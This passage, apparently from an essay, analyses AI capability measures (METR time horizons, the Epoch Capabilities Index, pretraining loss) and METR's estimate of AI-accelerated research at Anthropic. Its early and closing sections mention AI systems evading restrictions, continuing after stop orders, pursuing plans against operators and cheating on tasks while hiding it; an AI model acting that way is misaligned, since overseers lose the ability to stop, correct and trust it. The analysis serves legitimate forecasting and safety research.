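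Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that danger and general intelligence can occur separately. They define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could carry out cyberattacks on power grids and other vital systems. Another, "self-sustaining AI", could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A third, "recursive AI", could do all the research needed to create much better AI without human help. These definitions are much closer to the predicted loss of control than the AGI score is. For example, a system could meet the first definition even if it couldn't hear a rhythm or recognize a face.

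A low score on one ability is not a reliable safeguard either. GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, but developers can compensate by giving a model a longer record of its work or letting it keep files, as Frieder's agents do. That score therefore doesn't rule out the model carrying out a long plan against its operators. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such workarounds inefficient and fragile, and say they can create an illusion of general ability, but an attacker only needs them to work well enough for the attack to succeed.

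In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects to the popular comparison between humans facing superintelligence and gorillas facing humans. He says the comparison gives people a picture of helplessness but doesn't explain what the machine could do or how that would give it power over people who resist. An AGI score of 100 would not explain this either. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane similarly complains that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments we should be having.

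Researchers could test whether either score predicts anything about control. They could give several dozen models the same tools and instructions, then record how often each one tries to evade a restriction or keep working after an order to stop, and how often it succeeds. Then they could check whether models with higher scores try more often, and whether they succeed more often when they try. They would need to measure both because a clumsy model may try and fail, while a capable one may never try. ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup would already be a poor choice for this study, because the best models score almost the same on it, so their scores could not explain differences in their behavior.

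## Capability indices and task time horizons

A test is little use for ranking models once several get nearly everything right, as is now happening with ARC. People who forecast AI progress therefore prefer measures with no top score, or with a best possible value that models are still some way from reaching. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index, and OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Each procedure produces a number for capability, whereas Chalmers assumed that somebody could supply one and Bostrom did not specify units.

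### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can.
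2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task, and correct the results.
5. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rate at each length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

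The table gives invented results for two models that fit such a curve perfectly.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 37% |
| 64 hours | 10% | 16% |

In this example, Model A's odds of success are 9 to 1 on the shortest tasks, and each fourfold increase in task length divides those odds by three. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is four hours. Its 80% horizon is 42 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be 44 seconds if the same pattern held for tasks that short. Model B's 50% horizon is eight hours, twice as long as Model A's, but this raises the success rate on four-hour tasks only from 50% to 63%.

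The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

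A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. The people it times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a freelancer or new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

### Doubling times

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

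In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. A working week is around the top of her range, so events have supported that conclusion.

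Hours have a true zero, so a time horizon can meaningfully double. That doesn't mean the model's ability has doubled, or that each doubling takes the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, and then its progress would appear to slow down.

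The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would leave the growth rate unchanged because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

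### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, but measuring those skills is becoming harder.

METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra explains that few of those tasks were very long, and that the human times for the very long ones were more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so the results were compatible with a model that could do either most of a day's work or more than a week's. Adding longer tasks is also expensive, because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled labour, and some of them may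 fail.

The other difficulty is that computers cannot check the results of much important work. METR's update included some such work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

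Time horizons measured on checkable tasks are less useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion than for forecasting progress in programming. Developers train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which works much less well for choices whose results are vague or slow to arrive, such as which research direction to pursue. Designing a better AI system requires such choices. A rising time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore good evidence that models can do more of the work in AI research, but weaker evidence that they could direct it.

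### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number based on its scores on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. The idea comes from school examinations, where an examiner can compare two pupils who sat different papers if enough other pupils sat both papers to show which is harder.

AI models from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare directly, because the older one would fail today's benchmarks and the newer one would get full marks on those from 2023. But if a model from 2025 took both sets of benchmarks, Epoch can use its scores to link the two. Astronomers measure the distance to faraway stars by similar chains of inference, and Bridgman's warning about those chains applies here too, because the top and bottom of the index rest on different tests.

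To combine the scores, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores on it rise as capability rises.

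A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 27%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. A computer tries different values for capability, difficulty and steepness until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible.

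C and D affect the prediction only through their difference, so adding 100 to every C and every D would not change it. Neither would stretching the scale, if each benchmark became less steep to compensate. The scale therefore needs two points fixed by convention, as Celsius originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

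### What five points are worth

If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, a model that scores 174 is roughly four months ahead of one that scores 169.

The ECI has no true zero, so scores of 174 and 169 do not mean that the first model is 3% more capable than the second. If Epoch had set its two fixed points at 30 and 50, the same models would have scored 74 and 69, a difference of 7%.

Epoch AI says that an ECI value is an abstract number on its own, and publishes curves that convert it back into benchmark scores. The conversion depends heavily on the benchmark. The three benchmarks below are invented.

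| Benchmark | ECI of 169 | ECI of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 170, steepness 0.1 | 48% | 60% |
| Difficulty 170, steepness 0.3 | 43% | 77% |
| Difficulty 120, steepness 0.1 | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The ECI is an interval scale if we accept Epoch's statistical model. If the best ECI score rises by 7 points one year and by 14 the next, progress has doubled in speed, whichever two AI models Epoch uses as fixed points. But the equal steps come from the statistical model, not from the benchmark scores. Suppose we replace each capability C with 2^(C/10), do the same with each difficulty, and let the expected benchmark score depend on the ratio between the two instead of the difference. Every predicted score stays the same, but a steady gain of 14 points a year becomes growth of 164% a year. Both versions fit the benchmark results equally well, so a straight line on Epoch's chart neither supports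 nor refutes the claim that capability grows exponentially.

A bend in the line is more informative, because it means something changed. One bend came in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration at about that time, but not on every measure it tried. On an index built from WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. So whether AI progress sped up in 2024 depends partly on the kind of task. Epoch AI also notes that its method looks for one sudden break, though a real acceleration might be gradual.

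The bend also came at different times for different companies. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that the rate roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but not for Anthropic's until late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's bend to AI tools that help with its research, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale training of reasoning models, and that Anthropic got it later. The ECI can't settle this because it measures only how much the models improved. However, a one-off boost leads to a new straight line, while AI that speeds up its own development should keep bending the line upwards.

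### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model. To measure how well it predicts, they give it text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, a token given 1/10 adds 2.30, and a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing.

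OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to adopt this measure, which he calls perplexity or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's code, hoping they would help developers agree on safety standards. His proposal is close to Benthall's suggestion that the debate should focus on prediction because it can be scored.

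overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. It is a little surprising that so small a change in prediction should accompany such a large change in what the models can do.

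METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The factor is between four and ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

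Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

Loss has equal units and a true zero, at which a model predicts every token with certainty. No model can reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly what the lowest possible loss is. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove 15%. So loss is an excellent measure of prediction, but we can't say how close the models are to the best possible predictor.

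### What loss misses

OpenAI's figures are evidence that loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, which came out near the end of that period, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from training after the base-model stage, including training to reason at length. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic likewise reports that such training raised capabilities a great deal while hardly changing loss.

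In 2026 the mismatch runs the other way, as Techkoll reports that the loss bends but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index does. Three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that this skill improves scores on the two indices but not the loss. Until somebody tests this, people can cite the loss to argue for a sharp acceleration in 2026 or the indices to question it.

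The fall may also have an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved its problems, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, on top of computing power it had not yet used. If gw is right, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data.

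Yudkowsky, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a problem for using loss as a warning sign. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 has exact limits, but "further transformative capabilities" could mean better software or a machine that nobody can switch off. Treating the window as a danger zone would require a record of successfully predicting particular abilities from loss.

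### Altman's logarithm and Aschenbrenner's school grades

The best-known claims about growing machine intelligence are less precise than any of these measures. Sam Altman's formula says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock says nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity, but even if it is, the formula does not determine its size, because the result depends on the unit used to count resources. Suppose one model costs $100 million and another $1 billion. In base-10 logarithms, their intelligence is 8 and 9 if we count dollars, and 10 and 11 if we count cents. The second model is one unit ahead either way, but it is 12.5% more intelligent in dollars and 10% in cents.

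Altman's formula is more interesting as a prediction about some other measure, such as the ECI, than as a definition of intelligence. If it were a definition, no observation could contradict it, and paying more for the same chips would make a model more intelligent. But in "Three Observations" (2025), the essay that contains the formula, Altman also says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The same resources therefore buy more intelligence each year, so the formula can hold only for models of about the same date.

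"Situational Awareness" (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner expected another jump of the same size by 2027. The comparison relies on mental age, the idea from which IQ began, and has the same problem at the top of the scale. There is no school grade as far above a high-schooler as a high-schooler is above a preschooler, so we can't check whether a later model has reached it. The lower grades also fit badly, since a preschooler remembers what happened yesterday but GPT-4 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities were uneven.

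He also made a much better prediction in the same essay, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Employers know what that work is and can check whether a model does it. The school grades add only a reason to believe that the trend will continue.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require negotiating with colleagues. Models did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

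Companies have begun to publish data on their staff's use of AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with time horizons he estimated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models on September 1, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

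A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but part of it may come from how the comparison was made. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give to models are impossible. If 15% are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and few people would manage that at work. He also converts benchmark scores to the ECI and the ECI to hours, and errors in the two conversions add up. The gap looks smaller at lower reliability because time horizons are longer when a lower success rate is required, as with Model A, whose horizon was 42 minutes at 80% and four hours at 50%. Even so, Newsroom America reports that OpenAI agrees with the main point, that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection.

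Naam treats this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence is imminent. It is certainly a reason to doubt that a machine with a 40-hour horizon can replace an employee for a week. It is less reassuring about attacks. A 10% success rate would make an employee useless, but it gives a program an 88% chance of at least one successful break-in in 20 independent attempts. When failure has little consequence for the attacker, the 10% horizon matters more than the 80% one, and in the example above Model A's 10% horizon was 64 hours.

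None of these measures shows whether a model does what its operators want. A low loss means the model predicts text well, and a high ECI means it answers difficult questions. METR's method comes closest to observing disobedience, because its reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated, but they do this to remove the cheating from the score. For someone worried about control, the number of those runs and how often the models tried to hide the cheating would be more useful than the time horizon METR calculates afterwards.

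## METR's measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

A capability index can show that AI models are improving faster, but not why. For an intelligence explosion, the cause must be that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In 2026 METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Chalmers had suggested replacing "intelligence" in Good's argument with a narrower capacity, and METR's assessment is in effect an attempt to do that with data, using the ability to do AI research as the capacity.

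### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

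The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, according to a comment by the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, so the old one must have been about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. When METR varied the method, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. At 1.1, the last twelve months brought about 13 months' worth of earlier progress, a difference hardly anyone would notice, while at 2.9 they brought almost three years' worth. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised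 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

When METR includes other companies' models, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened.

A sudden jump from training a larger model can also look like a faster trend, but it is not evidence that AI is speeding up research. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, would fit the public models alone. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump followed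 by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points quite well. He also suspects that two of the unreleased models are other versions of public ones, which would leave fewer independent points.

### How METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.18 times as fast as it used to.

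The published part of METR's reasoning works by eliminating explanations other than help from AI. Faster growth in the computing power used for training would also make models improve faster, but METR is confident that this growth had not sped up. METR thinks other causes unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025, but a one-off improvement of that kind should raise the pace only temporarily, and the pace was still high a year later.

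METR's argument by elimination depends on how good its list of alternatives is, and the rest of its reasoning is secret. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers catch up. METR could name the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but not say what the evidence showed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's employees disagreed about it.

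The estimate could be too high for several reasons. Anthropic's models may be better suited to the benchmarks than to other work. The company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, so that catching up with competitors looks like acceleration. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist has made a similar suggestion, that Anthropic benefited from large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. METR also lists reasons the true figure could be higher, including that Anthropic may be closer to automating its research than the evidence suggests.

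Employees' estimates and code counts are both weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, some employees put the speed-up as high as 12 times in October. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had not thought about them for long. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

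A company could learn more by randomly assigning research projects to teams with the newest model or teams with last year's, then comparing their progress after three months. Half the projects would suffer from using the older model, which is presumably why no company competing with others wants to try it.

Readers also have to decide how far to trust METR. The nonprofit took no payment for the work, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A company in that position benefits from a reputation for rapid progress.

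However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not just confirming a prior belief. Their estimate was also higher than Anthropic's public estimate from August. It seems reasonable to treat the assessment as the honest opinion of informed people, which has some value, but much less than evidence that others could check.

### A threshold at twice the speed

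Anthropic has a written policy for deciding when its models need stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when:

1. It observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
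2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is a fairly good operational definition. It specifies a rate, a baseline and a cause without mentioning intelligence. But "capabilities" still needs a measure, and people can disagree about when AI began to contribute "much".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This appears to be the threshold Cotra describes, because Anthropic's report, published in August, discussed the same factor of two. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the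 assessment, thinks it already has.

Much of this disagreement is about rounding. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold on such a quantity would work better if the policy stated how sure the company must be that it has crossed the threshold, for example by requiring action once the chance is one in four.

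The comparison also has two versions that are easy to mix up. The policy compares the present pace of progress with the past pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August report as comparing the present pace with what it would be without AI. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic would have passed the threshold under the policy's comparison but not under the one Benzinga describes.

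### When a self-improving loop accelerates

A company can double its pace of research without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this in a 2025 paper, "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" They measured progress by software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same result from half the computation, so their argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

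Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that r is 0.8:

1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, doublings of the total effort. The total has to grow by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2.38 times as much work as the one before.
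3. After each doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research a day.
4. So each doubling takes 2.38 ÷ 2, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before, and the loop slows down.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. If r is 1.25, this factor is about 0.87, so the loop speeds up. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. The table uses an assumed six months for the first doubling.

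| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Efficiency grows a thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 29 months | 12.3 years |

Research gets harder in every row. When r is 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more work than the last, but the AI can do twice as much work by then. A critic therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI's capacity for work, not just that it grows. r measures that growth in countable units, unlike Bostrom's recalcitrance.

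The evidence on r is limited. Eth and Davidson drew on past progress in several kinds of software and thought that r could well be above 1. In later work, Davidson used a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both accelerating and slowing progress. At 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last. At 3.6, it would take 0.61 times as long. At 0.4, it would take 2.8 times as long, and the loop would soon almost stop.

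METR's 1.9 measures how fast Anthropic is progressing with people and AI working together and the supply of chips still growing, so it is not an estimate of r either. Estimating r would require knowing how much research effort went in and how much the algorithms improved. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. After METR's report, he thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the last is a little stronger. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way".

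### Whether computing power holds the loop back

The middle stage is the most disputed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it.

To estimate how much labour it might take to double the pace of growth in AI capabilities, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for how much faster software has to improve. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, the figure is three when compute and software each account for half of the growth, and 2.5 when software accounts for two-thirds.

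She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. For software to improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power, labour would have to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that labour would have to grow about tenfold, as if Anthropic's researchers each did ten days' work in a day.

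Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the 12 times that employees reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR had little confidence in those reports and Cotra assumes from the start that AI roughly doubled the pace. Her figure is what METR's conclusion would imply under a simple model, so it cannot confirm that conclusion.

The square-root rule also means that r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. If AI labour doubles but computing power does not, the research effort rises only 1.41 times. With r at 1.25, each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.23 times as long as the last (1.74 ÷ 1.41), so the loop in the previous table slows down instead of accelerating. The true threshold for r probably lies between 1 and 2, because more efficient software also lets many experiments run on less computing power.

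Some economists expect a much stricter limit, under which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. Davidson argues that METR's report rules this out, since progress at Anthropic doubled while computing power grew at its old rate. That follows only if METR is right about AI's share. More importantly, he points out that a bottleneck could still appear later. The table compares the square-root rule with an invented rule under which research can never go more than four times as fast without more computing power.

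| AI multiplies research labour by | Research speed, square-root rule | Research speed, rule with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 3.9 times |

Either rule could describe a company whose research had roughly doubled in speed, especially if the company did not know exactly how much labour its AI supplied, but the two rules give very different results later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets.

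Another possible limit Davidson mentions is that some algorithms may be useful only in very large models. Researchers would need ever larger training runs to discover them, which a fixed set of chips could not support, however skilled the researchers were.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

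Yudkowsky's reactor comparison illustrates this. A loop that just sustains itself returns one unit of further improvement for every unit that goes in. If the loop is five times too weak to sustain itself, one unit leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units including the first. AI would be adding a quarter to the progress that people made, which is useful but not an explosion. If the loop is ten times too weak, AI adds only a ninth.

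Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's main arguments:

- AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- There was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

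METR's report came out six weeks later and is direct evidence against the last of these, at least for one company. Naam had relied on public data, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models the public cannot use. A defender of Naam can still point to the estimate of 1.4 across all companies and to the low end of METR's range.

The argument from short tasks is correct but proves less than it seems to. If AI instantly did half the work in a research project and people did the rest as before, the project would take half as long. The pace could therefore double while AI still could not run a project by itself. METR found something similar, reporting that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

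METR and Naam can therefore both be right. METR estimated how much AI has sped up research so far, while Naam asks how much the next improvement in AI will add to that speed. Similarly, power tools greatly speed up building a house but do little to speed up the design of better power tools.

Diminishing returns are a more serious objection. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. They fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising resource requirements alone are compatible with an explosion, as the row for r = 1.25 shows. But the finding counts against the more extreme forecasts, and it shifts the argument to how quickly returns diminish, which data could in principle answer.

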